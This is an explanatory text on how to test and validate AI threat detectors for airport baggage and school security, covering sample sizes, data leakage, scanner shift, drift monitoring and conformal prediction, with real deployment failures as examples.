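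Models with similar accuracy and calibration error can still differ in ways that only another test reveals. *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (Anderson, Stewart et al., 2023), a paper from four US national laboratories that develop software to detect nuclear weapons activity, reports an example. One team compared three versions of a model that sorts scientific abstracts into 60 disciplines. All three had a calibration error of about 0.13 and an accuracy of 67% to 69%. Each version also produced a set of credible disciplines for every abstract, and that set contained the right one 70% of the time for one version and 83% for another.

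### How many threats a test needs

Suppose a system has detection probability *D*, and a laboratory tests it on *n* independent threats, so that the result for one doesn't change the odds for the next. The chance that it catches all of them is $D^n$. If it does, the lower 95% bound on its detection probability is the value that would have produced a perfect result exactly 5% of the time:

$$D_L^{\,n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad D_L = 0.05^{1/n}$$

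Solving for *n* gives the number of tests, $\ln 0.05 / \ln D$, rounded up. If the laboratory allows one miss, it has to add the chance of exactly one miss to the chance of none, and the condition becomes

$$D^n + n\,D^{n-1}(1-D) \le 0.05$$

| Detection probability to show | Tests needed with no miss | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

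If the classifier misses no threats during testing, the number of test threats needed for 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the permitted miss rate. A permitted miss rate ten times lower therefore requires ten times as many threats. The same calculation applies in other safety fields. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) mentions a target of one failure in 10,000 demands for the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Showing with 99% confidence that the system meets this target would take about 46,000 independent tests without a failure.

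Before testing begins, a laboratory has to decide how many misses it will allow. If it planned 59 tests, saw a miss and then continued to 93, it would have given the system two chances to pass, and the confidence would be below 95%.

A test that allows no misses also fails many good systems. A system that detects 97.5% of threats has half the misses that a 95% requirement permits, but it would complete 59 tests without a miss only 22% of the time. With 153 tests and up to three misses allowed, the confidence is the same and that system passes 47% of the time. A vendor whose system fails the short test may therefore reasonably ask for a longer one, but not to repeat the short test until the system passes.

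Repeated attempts are a common way to get a good result from a mediocre system. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions, each with a detection probability of exactly 0.95, and tests each on 59 fresh threats. The chance that at least one version detects all 59 is 63%. Reusing the same threats adds another problem, because developers learn which ones cause trouble and adjust the system to them. Anderson and colleagues warn that such re-evaluation often leaks test information into development unintentionally.

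The threshold must also be chosen carefully. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues test software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills, where a miss means classifying a child as an adult. After the test, they set the threshold at whatever level catches every child in it, and report how many adults the software would let through without a check. They warn that choosing the threshold afterwards can make the result too optimistic. The bound above still holds for independent cases if the developer commits to that exact rule in advance, but it is not guaranteed if the developer tries several rules and keeps the best.

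In the simulation, the software let through 82% of adults after a test with 60 children, 71% after one with 600 and 77% after one with 1,500. The 71% figure is the lowest because one child had an unusually high age estimate. Similarly, one bag with a very odd threat could force a baggage system to use a threshold that sets off alarms for a large share of harmless luggage.

The false alarm rate is much easier to measure because harmless bags are plentiful. If 10,000 ordinary bags produce 170 false alarms, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 1.9%.

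### Three hundred scans of ten objects

The formula requires the number of independent threats, but laboratories usually count scans. Suppose a laboratory scans each of 10 objects 30 times, in different bags and positions, and the system detects the object in all 300 scans. If the scans were independent, the lower bound on detection would be 0.990. But scans of the same object tend to succeed or fail together, because its material and shape stay the same.

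Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If each object contributes *m* scans, and any two scans of one object have correlation ρ, then *n* scans carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With *m* = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 scans are worth 300/15.5, or about 19. The lower bound then falls from 0.990 to about 0.86.

The correction is an approximation here, but a simple example matches it. Suppose the system always catches 74% of the objects a smuggler might use and catches each of the others in only 43% of scans. Its average detection probability is 0.85, and the correlation between scans of one object is 0.5. About one time in 20, all ten of the laboratory's objects would be ones the system always catches, and it would pass all 300 scans. If the misses were spread more evenly over the objects, the same correlation would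 give a higher bound, but a laboratory that has seen no misses can't tell how they cluster.

More scans of the same objects add little information. With ρ = 0.5, ten objects count as at most 20 independent tests, however many times they are scanned, while 300 different objects scanned once each would count as 300.

Public datasets contain many images of the same objects. PIDray has 47,677 images of threats in 12 classes, but Zhang and colleagues used only 2 to 15 physical items per class. In the extreme case where every scan of an item gives the same result, perfect detection of a class with 15 items would show only that the detection probability for new items is at least 0.82, or at least 0.22 for a class with two items.

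Nobody knows ρ exactly before testing, so a careful laboratory reports how its conclusion changes with different values of ρ. The paper containing the Sizewell example provides a comparable check for software, a theorem that lets an assessor see how much confidence remains when the tests may not have been independent.

### Why each threat type needs its own result

An average detection probability can hide a serious weakness on one kind of threat, which a smuggler who learned of it would exploit. Suppose a test set has 900 handguns and 100 sheet explosives. A system that detects 99% of the handguns but only 60% of the explosives has an average detection probability of 0.951.

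Published results often show differences that large between types. *ALDI-ray* (Heidari, Wang and Zuo, 2025) reports scores for PSN, a detector designed to cope with unfamiliar X-ray scanners. PSN averages 54.8 out of 100 across ten types of object, but scores 91.4 on laptops and 18.2 on knives.

*Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023), by engineers at Sandia, recommends reporting results for subgroups that matter to the system's purpose or that the data may underrepresent. This requires many more tests. Showing a detection probability of 0.95 for each of ten threat types, for example, takes 590 threats instead of 59. If the laboratory wants 95% confidence that all ten claims hold together, each claim needs a stricter test, and the total rises to about 1,040.

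The same type of threat can also be easy to detect in one dataset and hard in another. In Cani and colleagues' comparison of ten detectors, guns were among the most recognisable objects in the SIXray dataset but among the hardest in PIDray, which includes deliberately hidden items. Anyone reporting a result for guns therefore has to say how they were packed.

### Near-duplicates on both sides of the split

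Developers usually reserve part of their data for testing, and the simplest way is to pick the images at random. But if the collection contains near-duplicates, a model can classify a test image correctly because it memorised an almost identical one during training. The test then measures memorisation rather than how well the model classifies new images.

This happens easily with wildlife cameras. One animal sets off a burst of almost identical frames, and a random split puts some on each side. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) avoids this by grouping images, for example all frames from one camera within ten minutes, and assigning each whole group to one side. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), an engineer who works on driving software describes making the mistake by pooling images from several vehicles and splitting them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation.

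Labels and file names don't always reveal duplicates. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examines datasets that turn software files into pictures so that an image classifier can look for malware. In one published split, an app in the training data and an app in the test data had different digital fingerprints but produced identical pixels.

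*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a dataset of images of discarded computer hardware, measures leakage between training and test data. It reduces each image to a 64-bit code and groups images whose codes differ from a central image's code by at most 6 bits. The leakage rate, the share of test images with a group mate in the training data, was 75% with a random split and zero when the developers kept each group within a single split.

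Suppose a model correctly classifies 99% of the test images whose near-duplicates were in its training data and 80% of the rest. With a leakage rate of 75%, its measured accuracy would be 94%, but its accuracy on new images would be 80%.

Removing near-duplicates isn't enough if the training and test sets still share a source. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a popular archive of time series, points out that when the same subject, device or recording session appears in both sets, a model can pass by recognising the source instead of the class. In baggage screening, such sources include the physical threat object, the suitcase and the scanning session. *Automated detection of smuggled high-risk security threats using Deep Learning* (2016) shows that this overlap can be avoided, since its training and test cargo images shared neither threat objects nor backgrounds.

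### Testing on another scanner

Even a clean split between training and test data is internal validation if both sets come from the same sites and sensors. External validation uses data from sites, sensors or periods not used in development. The radar networks whose accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8% on new ground had done well on an internal test.

*OneFocus* (2026) provides the nearest thing to a controlled comparison for X-ray baggage images. It reports results for STING-BEE, the vision-language model by Velayudhan and colleagues, on the dataset they made for it. STING-BEE scored 46.5 mAP at locating threats after training on that dataset, and 38.8 after training on a different collection that excluded every image from the first. The model and the test images were the same, so the training data account for the loss of nearly eight points. But the two collections differ in more than their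 scanners, so the result doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the hardware.

A change of scanner can also alter which system looks best. The EDS dataset has images of everyday objects from three scanners, and its standard test trains a detector on one scanner and tests it on another. Cani and colleagues ran all six pairings. These are the results for two of their detectors, as mAP on a scale from 0 to 1:

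| Detector | SIXray, same source | PIDray, same source | EDS, different scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.547 |
| Co-DETR | 0.893 | 0.852 | 0.653 |

A buyer who saw only the first two columns would choose YOLOv8, which is clearly worse on unfamiliar scanners. The datasets contain different objects, so the table doesn't show how much a change of scanner reduces accuracy, but the comparison between detectors within the last column is still valid.

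Velayudhan and colleagues report even lower figures. They trained five models on their own scans and tested them on SIXray and PIDray images, using only threat types that the datasets share. The models located between 1.3% and 8.7% of threats with a box that overlapped the true one by at least half. When an overlap of a quarter was enough, the best model located 21.5%. These figures understate how useful the models might be, because an officer would open a flagged bag even if the box was in the wrong place. But they are still far too low for anyone to assume that a model that worked on one scanner will work on a new one.

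Some methods do much better by adapting to the new scanner. Heidari and colleagues' strongest version scored between 61.5 and 79.4 on the six EDS pairings, but it had trained on unlabelled images from the scanner it was then tested on. The result is relevant to airports that can collect such images before installation, but it isn't strictly external validation and doesn't predict how the system would do on a fourth scanner.

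The number of sites matters for the same reason as the number of objects. Testing on ten thousand images from one new airport gives a lot of evidence about performance there but little about performance at other airports. If a system meets its requirement at five airports chosen at random, the same formula gives 95% confidence only that it would do so at 55% or more of all airports. To show with the same confidence that it would do so at 95% or more, it would have to meet the requirement at all of 59 randomly chosen airports.

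### When real threats are scarce

All these calculations assume that testers can obtain the threats. Testers usually draw data at random from whatever is available, but in monitoring for nuclear weapons activity, the events of interest are rare, the gaps in the data are not random, and some groups of cases are very small. Anderson and colleagues conclude that a representative test set may be difficult or impossible to assemble.

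In the paper, Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested a way of making a classifier less sensitive to noise and reported that it "can greatly enhance" the classifier's robustness. At the lowest noise level, accuracy rose from 84.38% to 87.50%. Every accuracy in the comparison is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that the test had only 32 examples. If so, that improvement is one more correct answer, and even the largest gain, from 8 correct answers to 13, could easily be due to chance.

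When known answers are scarce, checking explanations is not a reliable substitute, because an explanation can look right even when the classification is wrong. The Oak Ridge experts expected explanations of spectrograms, which plot a signal's frequencies over time, to show vertical stripes. A network trained only on ordinary photographs sometimes produced exactly those stripes while classifying the spectrograms as "curtains".

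Engineers test detectors with substitutes for real threats. Explosive simulants copy only some properties of the real material, typically density and effective atomic number. If a detector uses only those properties, a simulant that matches them is a fair test. A neural network may also respond to grain, texture or the shape of the packaging, and then it could detect the simulant but miss the explosive. A laboratory can compare the two by scanning live samples at a secure site, but 20 different samples without a miss would show only that the detection probability is at least 0.86, with 95% confidence.

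Staged threats use real or realistic objects in bags that researchers pack themselves, so the results cover only the hiding places the researchers thought of. Velayudhan and colleagues spent about 3,109 hours preparing, scanning and annotating their bags, which included explosive devices and 3D-printed guns. Their dataset has only 949 scans without a threat. Even if a system raised no alarm on any of these, its false alarm rate could still be 0.3%, or about 4,000 bags a day at American volumes.

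Another approach is to insert a threat's image into a scan of a harmless bag. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016) describes this as a way to make up for the shortage of real threat images. In a two-dimensional X-ray image, each pixel records how much of the beam gets through. If a bag lets through 50% of the beam at some point and a knife lets through 40%, the two together let through about 20%, so software can insert the knife by multiplying the two images. Airports use the technique to monitor their officers. According to *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (2020), the image library must contain at least 1,000 images of 250 threat objects.

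Inserting a threat into an X-ray image by multiplication leaves out some of the physics, such as X-rays that scatter off the threat and reach the wrong part of the detector. Insertion is harder in CT, because a dense object changes the reconstructed image around it. The 2016 cargo study cites research that found inserted threats indistinguishable from real ones, but a classifier may pick up traces that a person would not notice. A simple control is to insert harmless objects, such as a hairbrush, by the same procedure. If alarms rise for these objects, the system is partly detecting the insertion.

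Generative models can now produce entire threat images. Researchers have mostly studied whether artificial images help with training, and their findings have changed. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2019), adding images with inserted threats to the real training images did not improve a detector. *Taming Generative Synthetic Data for X-ray Prohibited Item Detection* (2025) reports that generated images consistently improved several detectors. These improvements don't make generated images suitable for validation, because a detection probability measured on them covers only generated threats. Applying it to real threats requires evidence that the system misses both kinds equally often, and collecting that evidence requires real threats.

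### What a passed test leaves open

A detection probability is an average over the threat set and conditions in the claim, so it can't guarantee the result for any single bag. A system with a true detection probability of 0.99 has almost a 10% chance of missing at least one of the next ten threats. The chance of a miss also varies from bag to bag. If most of the misses involve knives under laptops, a bag containing a laptop is riskier than the average suggests, even though the average is correct.

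A laboratory test doesn't make an individual alarm more certain, because the share of alarms that are real depends on the base rate of threats, which the test can't measure. A calibrated probability would use more of what the scanner recorded about the bag, but it would still describe a group of similar bags, some with threats and some without.

Validation also doesn't identify the cause of an error. If a system misses 4 of 200 knives, the count doesn't show whether the blades were too thin, lay at an awkward angle or were behind something dense. Engineers can rescan the same knives, changing one condition at a time. An explanation may help them choose which condition to change first. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out that the system used a shortcut, such as detecting the foam blocks that held the knives in place.

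## Why a good test result may not hold in operation

A detector that had learned to recognise the laboratory's foam blocks would fail at an airport, because smugglers don't pack knives in them. But a detector without this flaw can also do worse in use than in its test, because its error rates depend on what it screens as well as how it works.

A system's operational profile is the mix of items, threats, sensors and conditions that it meets in use. Distribution shift is a difference between those and the data that people used to build or test the system. It can be as simple as a different mix of threats. Suppose a system detects 98% of type A threats and 60% of type B threats. If $w_k$ is the share of threats that belong to type *k*, and $D_k$ is the detection probability for that type, the overall detection probability is

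$$D = \sum_k w_k D_k$$

| Setting | Share of type A | Share of type B | Overall detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.942 |
| Operation with equal shares | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| Operation with type B only | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

The system misses 5.8% of threats in the test and 21% in an operation with equal shares, although the model and threshold are the same. Explanations would not reveal the change, because any given bag gets the same explanation in both settings.

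If the laboratory reports a separate result for each type, an airport can work out the overall detection rate for any mix of types. Overall detection stays at 0.90 or above, for example, only if type B makes up no more than 21% of threats. But airports rarely know their mix, and they know least about the threats that get through. An airport that can't estimate its mix should plan for the lower of the two rates, 0.60.

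### What changes after installation

Recalculating the average works only if the rate for each type stays the same, and several things can change that rate, including the harmless contents of luggage. Suppose a system alarms on 1% of ordinary harmless bags but 20% of harmless bags full of creams and gels. If such bags go from 5% to 15% of luggage in the holiday season, the false alarm rate rises from about 2% to almost 4%. More clutter can also hide threats, so the detection rate may fall at the same time.

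Sensors wear out. In the earlier bell-curve illustration, if an ageing scanner lowered every score by 0.5, detection would fall from 95% to 87% and the false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.5%. Staff would notice only the drop in false alarms, and might well think the scanner had improved.

Replacing the scanner can move the scores in either direction. A software update creates a version the laboratory has not tested, even if the update improves average performance. For example, an update might raise detection of type A threats from 98% to 99% and lower detection of type B threats from 60% to 50%. On the original test set, where 90% of the threats are type A, overall detection would barely change, from 94.2% to 94.1%. In the operation where both types are equally common, it would fall from 79% to 74.5%.

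Opponents also adapt, and unlike wear or holiday luggage, they make whatever changes hurt the system most. In this example, they would use only type B. Past threats are then a poor guide to future ones, and the lowest detection probability among all the threats an opponent could use matters more than the average over a test set. The laboratory may not have tested the threat with the lowest probability.

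### Airport machines that no longer met their requirements

Airport screening equipment has shown this kind of decline. According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Aviation Security* (2019), the Department of Homeland Security removed a sample of explosives trace detectors, which look for residue, and bottled liquid scanners from airports in 2015 and 2016 and tested them in its laboratory. The Transportation Security Administration had certified both technologies before deployment, but some units of each no longer met the requirement for detection, for false alarms, or for both. One trace detector had a detection probability much lower than required.

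TSA officials blamed poor maintenance and told GAO that they had introduced better controls. But TSA didn't test the machines after deploying them, so it couldn't tell whether the controls worked. It relied partly on calibration, which here means a routine equipment check and is unrelated to calibrated probabilities. To calibrate a baggage scanner, an officer runs a kit of items of various densities through it and checks that they appear correctly on the monitor. GAO pointed out that a machine could pass this check even after its detection had degraded.

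An explanation probably wouldn't have revealed the problem. Explanation software starts from the sensor's reading, so if a neglected sensor picks up too little of an explosive, a faithful explanation describes how the classifier handled the faulty reading. An engineer might notice a change in the readings by comparing explanations for the same sample from month to month, but that requires running a known sample through the machine, and the engineer can then check directly whether the machine alarms.

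Testing has improved slowly since the audit. TSA adopted a policy in 2020 and now plans to review each technology every two to three years. Because it can't use live explosives or simulants at airports, it measures parts of the detection process, such as image quality. In February 2026, TSA told GAO that it had tested image quality on body scanners and had a plan to test for wear in CT scanners. GAO was still waiting for the results and listed its recommendation as partially addressed. Even good results would be indirect evidence, since someone also has to establish how much detection falls as image quality declines.

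### A missed knife and a higher sensitivity setting

The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in a complaint that Evolv Technologies had deceptively advertised that its AI-powered scanners would detect all weapons. More than 800 American schools had the scanners at the time. The commission cited a school where, in October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that somebody then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity afterwards, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

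These are allegations, and the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) asked a court to approve an agreed settlement. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, the company maintains that the FTC challenged its past marketing and not the core efficacy of its products. The 50% figure could mean that half of harmless students set off the scanner, in which case a school with 1,000 students would have to check about 500 of them every morning. It could also mean that half of the alarms were false, which would be far better than most systems in this field.

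Either way, the episode follows the pattern of a threshold change, in which a school catches more knives but also stops more students with laptops and binders. An explanation could not have helped the school on the morning of the stabbing, because there was no alarm to explain. If the scanner kept its data, engineers could have used an explanation afterwards to investigate why the knife scored low. For the false alarms, an explanation might have identified the laptop as the cause, but a guard who opens the bag finds the laptop anyway. To learn beforehand how often the scanner missed knives, somebody had to carry knives through it and count the misses.

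The settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' detection, their false alarm rates or any test results. A buyer can ask to see each of these claims measured.

### School cameras that look for guns

Other schools use software that searches video from their security cameras for visible guns. Antioch High School in Nashville was running such a system, made by Omnilert, when a student shot and killed a 16-year-old in the cafeteria in January 2025. The system raised no alarm. In Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026), Omnilert confirmed that the gun never came into view of a camera running the detection software. The company has since recommended enabling the software on all eligible cameras where feasible.

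A test on images that all contain a visible gun can't measure this kind of failure. A school's chance of getting a warning is the chance that a gun comes into view of a suitable camera in time, multiplied by the chance that the software then detects it. If those chances were, hypothetically, 60% and 95%, the school would get a warning 57% of the time. An explanation would not have helped at Antioch, because none of the analysed images contained the gun. A floor plan showing which cameras ran the software would have revealed the gap. In his HSToday column, Bailey recommends that agencies look for such coverage gaps in their warning systems, including areas that nobody ever observed well.

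According to Matthews (2026) in *What is Omnilalert?*, an injured student sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that the company did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit the system. A validation claim should include all four in its "conditions" part.

Omnilert's best-known false alarm happened outside Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, in October 2025. A student was eating from a bag of Doritos while he waited for a ride home. The software flagged him and, according to a later lawsuit, put the probability of a gun at 90%. Omnilert's staff forwarded the alert, and school safety officials cancelled it within two minutes. Police came anyway after a mix-up over the cancellation, and the student told WMAR that officers pointed guns at him and handcuffed him (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*).

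According to Matthews, Maryland's inspector general for education found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school district over two years, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. If Omnilert forwarded all of the remaining 4%, fewer than one flagged object in 2,500 led to a justified call. Newsweek discloses that its staff used an AI assistant to produce this article, so the figures need checking against the inspector general's own report. Not all the other alerts were false alarms, because some involved replica guns or other objects worth inspecting. Still, the figures show why a stated probability of 90% means little without a record of how often alerts with that score were right.

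An explanation could have helped here, though probably not in time. An overlay would presumably have highlighted the boy's hand and the bag, exactly where a gun would have been, so it might have made the alarm more convincing. The alerts could already include enlarged images with the suspected weapon highlighted. The inspector general later attributed the alert to a combination of the student's hand movements, the object's position and its reflective surface. An explanation method might supply this kind of account, which suggests testing the system on people holding shiny packaging to measure the false alarm rate.

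A rival company, ZeroEyes, also has people review its alerts, but a Florida middle school still went into lockdown over a clarinet (Jacobs, *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*). The principal warned parents about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests that the way the student held the clarinet contributed. ZeroEyes trained its software on more than 100 types of firearm, but false alarms depend at least as much on which harmless objects and poses the training data include. The company has released little data on its error rates.

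Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania switched off a detector called Wi-AI because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the school was one of several that had agreed to help train the system. Schools are a sensible place to collect training data, but if a system still needs that data, how well it works in schools has not yet been established.

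### Most misses never enter the record

The school cases became public because a student got hurt, police drew their guns or a school shut something down. They show that such failures happen, but not how often. An operator's own records may be a better source, but they are also incomplete because officers rarely open a bag that the system has cleared.

Suppose 1,000 bags contain knives. Officers open every bag that alarms and a random 1% of the bags that don't, and they find every knife in the bags they open. With a true detection probability of 0.79, they find 790 knives in bags that alarmed and about two in bags that didn't. The record then suggests that the system detected 99.7% of the knives. In general, if *r* is the share of cleared bags that officers open, the recorded rate is

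$$D_{\text{recorded}} = \frac{D}{D + r(1-D)}$$

If the true detection probability were 0.942, the recorded rate would be 99.9%. A fall to 0.79, as in the threat-mix example, would lower the recorded rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

Opening cleared bags at random allows a correction, because each knife found that way represents about 100 missed knives. Two such finds suggest about 200 misses and a detection probability of about 0.80. But two finds are also consistent with anything from about 24 to 720 misses, or a detection probability between 0.52 and 0.97. If officers instead open cleared bags that look suspicious, the correction fails because those bags don't represent the rest.

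Even opening cleared bags is not a practical way to find missed bombs. In the earlier example of ten threats per million bags and a detection probability of 0.95, officers would have to open about two million cleared bags, on average, to find one.

The gap in the record can also make the next version of the classifier worse. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* describes systems that keep learning from new data after deployment. If developers label every cleared bag as harmless, each missed threat becomes a training example that teaches the system to miss similar threats.

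### Checks during use

Covert tests avoid this problem because the testers know where the threats are. They send people through a checkpoint with prohibited items and count how many get through. In 2015, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general used such tests and found vulnerabilities at airport checkpoints, and the department and TSA set up a team to address them, according to GAO. A covert test checks the sensor, the software and the staff together, so a failure doesn't show which was at fault. The number of tests is usually small, so the binomial bound leaves a lot of uncertainty. Covert tests also share the limits of other staged threats.

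Inserting threat images into real scans is cheaper, and operators can do it every day. But the software adds the threat after the scanner has taken its reading, so wear in the X-ray tube or detector doesn't affect the threat's image. A scanner could lose much of its sensitivity without any change in the results for inserted threats. Inserted images are therefore better for checking the staff and the software than the machine.

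Periodic recertification can check the machine if the tester has real threats or good substitutes, but with reviews every two to three years, a fault that develops just after one review could persist until the next. Small machines can go back to a laboratory for testing, but TSA officials told GAO that moving large installed ones would not be feasible. A recertification also applies only to the version tested, so a major software update should lead to a new test even if the next review is not yet due.

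Drift monitoring software continuously compares recent inputs or scores with those from an earlier period and warns the operator when they differ by more than chance would explain. It can do this without knowing the correct answers. The Sandia paper *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* recommends regular reviews of this kind, along with tests on independent data from the place where the system runs. One of its examples is a vehicle recogniser that becomes outdated as manufacturers release new models.

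Monitoring would detect the ageing scanner's decline in the bell-curve illustration. At 10,000 bags a day and a false alarm rate of 2%, the scanner normally raises about 200 false alarms a day, with a standard deviation of about 14. After the scores drop, it raises about 54. A single day's count would be enough to show the change, provided somebody treats a fall in alarms as a warning.

Drift monitoring detects changes that affect many inputs, whether or not they affect errors. If smugglers switched from threat type A to type B, the change would affect perhaps ten bags in a million, far too few to shift any average. Holiday luggage, however, could set off the monitor without any loss of detection. An operator therefore still has to run a test with known answers to find out whether the error rate has changed.

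### Refusing to classify unfamiliar inputs

A classifier returns an answer for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data. Operators can add a check that sends unfamiliar inputs to a person instead. Smith and colleagues, in a Sandia study of cybersecurity classifiers, proposed three measures for deciding how far to trust a single output. All three treat an input's features as the coordinates of a point in space.

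Closeness to training data measures how strongly a new point belongs to a cluster of training points, from 0 for an outlier to 1. It assumes that nearby points should get the same answer and that the model has learned the right answer for them. In practice, it also needs enough training data to form meaningful clusters.

The extrapolation measure tests whether a point lies inside the convex hull of the training points, the shape that a sheet stretched tightly around them would enclose. Computing the hull exactly is impractical with many features, so the team checked three features at a time and kept the largest distance outside the hull. The measure assumes that the model is reliable everywhere inside the hull, including in regions with no training data. In one simulation, the training data formed two hollow spheres, one inside the other. Test points in the empty centre lay deepest inside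 the hull, so the measure rated them more trustworthy than points on the spheres.

Class ambiguity is the distance from a point to the boundary where the classifier's answer changes. If the distance is short, a slight change in the reading could change the answer. Trusting the answers for points far from the boundary assumes that the boundary is in the right place, which is least certain far from the training data. In another simulation, points well outside the training data were 0.99 from the boundary and points among the training data were 0.50 from it, so the unfamiliar points looked safer by this measure alone.

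Smith and colleagues then applied the measures to the malicious-PDF detector. It had learned from a research collection. They compared that collection with files gathered from real network traffic and with malicious files that attackers had altered to avoid detection. By the team's count, 57% of the traffic files and 53% of the altered files got past the detector. These are the average values:

| Measure | Research collection | Real traffic | Altered files |
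|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to training data | 0.742 | 0.091 | 0 |
| Distance outside the training region | 0 | 0.002 | 0.084 |
| Distance from the decision boundary | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.017 |

Closeness gave a clear warning about both new sets, the altered files and the traffic files. The extrapolation measure placed every altered file outside the training region. This surprised the team, who had expected attackers to hide among ordinary files. But the traffic files were on average barely outside the region, even though the detector did badly on them. Distance from the boundary was almost the same for the altered files as for the training data, so it would have given no warning about them.

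The closeness measure is also fragile. In a simulation with about 85,000 training points and eight features, adding 20 distant points caused the clustering software to merge the two main classes into one cluster. Average closeness scores for unfamiliar test points then rose from between 0.72 and 0.87 to 0.99 or more. The team could not say what score should count as too low. They also noted that distances between images are difficult to calculate, so the measure would need further work before it could be used on X-ray scans.

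The team also used the altered files to test three established methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs. Each method's score is the chance that it rates a random altered file as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. The methods scored 96%, 79% and 59%. The team calls these results preliminary, and they cover only one kind of attack. To catch 95% of the altered files, the methods also had to flag between 72% and nearly 100% of the familiar ones. The method that scored 96% is the one reported to flag nearly 100%, but one of those figures must be wrong, because a method with that false-alarm rate could score at most about 95%. Even at the lowest rate, 72%, a baggage system handling American volumes would send almost a million ordinary checked bags a day to an officer.

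### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each input a set of possible classes rather than a measure of how strange the input is. It comes with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right class.

Suppose a laboratory keeps back 99 threat scans that played no part in training and ranks them by the classifier's score. It takes the fifth-lowest score as a cut-off, and any new bag that scores at least that much keeps the label "possible threat". If a new threat comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the cut-off only if it lands in one of the lowest five, so it keeps the label 95% of the time. For *n* threats and a permitted miss rate α, the cut-off is the score in place

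$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counting from the highest. The argument works for any classifier, even a bad one, which simply gives the "possible threat" label to more harmless bags.

The laboratory does the same for harmless bags, with a cut-off at the other end of the scale. In the bell-curve illustration, if the cut-offs keep the correct label for 99% of each class, every bag scoring between about 1.37 and 2.33 keeps both labels. Those bags, which include about 7.5% of the harmless ones, would go to an officer. Calibrating the two classes separately is important because, if the laboratory pooled all bags and only one in 100,000 held a threat, the sets could include the correct label for 95% of bags while excluding it for every threat.

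The guarantee is an average over threats and over possible sets of calibration scans, so it doesn't apply to each type of threat or to any particular bag. It also depends on the new threats being exchangeable with the calibration threats, meaning that any order of the combined list is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks that assumption. Suppose the calibration set is 90% type A and 10% type B, and the cut-off keeps 98% of type A threats and 68% of type B. The average is 95%, which meets the guarantee. If the two types are equally common in operation, the average falls to 83%, and the method gives no sign of the drop. Operators who know the new mix can restore the guarantee by weighting the calibration scans to match it, but an opponent who chooses threats because the system handles them badly won't reveal that mix.

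## What explanations do to the people who act on alarms

An officer has to decide what to do when a classifier flags a bag or leaves it with two possible labels. An explanation can't establish the classifier's error rate, but it might still be worth showing if it helped the officer decide. Researchers have tested whether explanations help airport screeners, factory workers, doctors and cybersecurity analysts make decisions.

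### Reliance, trust and satisfaction

Appropriate reliance means operators accept the system's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people how confident they feel in a tool. Satisfaction is an opinion of the explanation itself, for example that it seems clear and complete. An officer could like an explanation, trust the system and still accept a wrong alarm.

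Questionnaires therefore can't measure appropriate reliance. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no real content produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of operators who deal with cyberattacks on drones, uses questionnaires for trust and for opinions of the explanation, but measures reliance by what the operators do. It records their decisions before and after they see the system's interface and computes two ratios, relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) and relative positive self-reliance (RSR). In their usual form, these are

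$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first decisions corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first decisions followed by right advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first decisions kept after wrong advice}}{\text{all right first decisions followed by wrong advice}}$$

An operator who always obeys the system has an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0. For an operator who always ignores it, the figures are reversed.

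### Why to test the officer and the classifier together

Suppose a classifier has detection probability *D* and false alarm rate *F*. Let *a* be the share of its correct alarms that the officer accepts, and *b* the share of its wrong alarms. If the officer also looks at bags that did not alarm, let *m* be the share of missed threats that the officer finds, and *u* the share of harmless bags that the officer stops anyway. Together they achieve

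$$D_{\text{pair}} = Da + (1-D)m, \qquad F_{\text{pair}} = Fb + (1-F)u$$

A laboratory test of the classifier measures only *D* and *F*. In alarm-only screening, *m* and *u* are zero, so if the classifier detects 95% of threats and the officer accepts 85% of its correct alarms, together they detect 81% of threats.

The other four quantities depend on the person and the display as well as the classifier. CASRA (2021), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, notes that the benefit of an aid depends on its reliability and on how well the operator performs without it.

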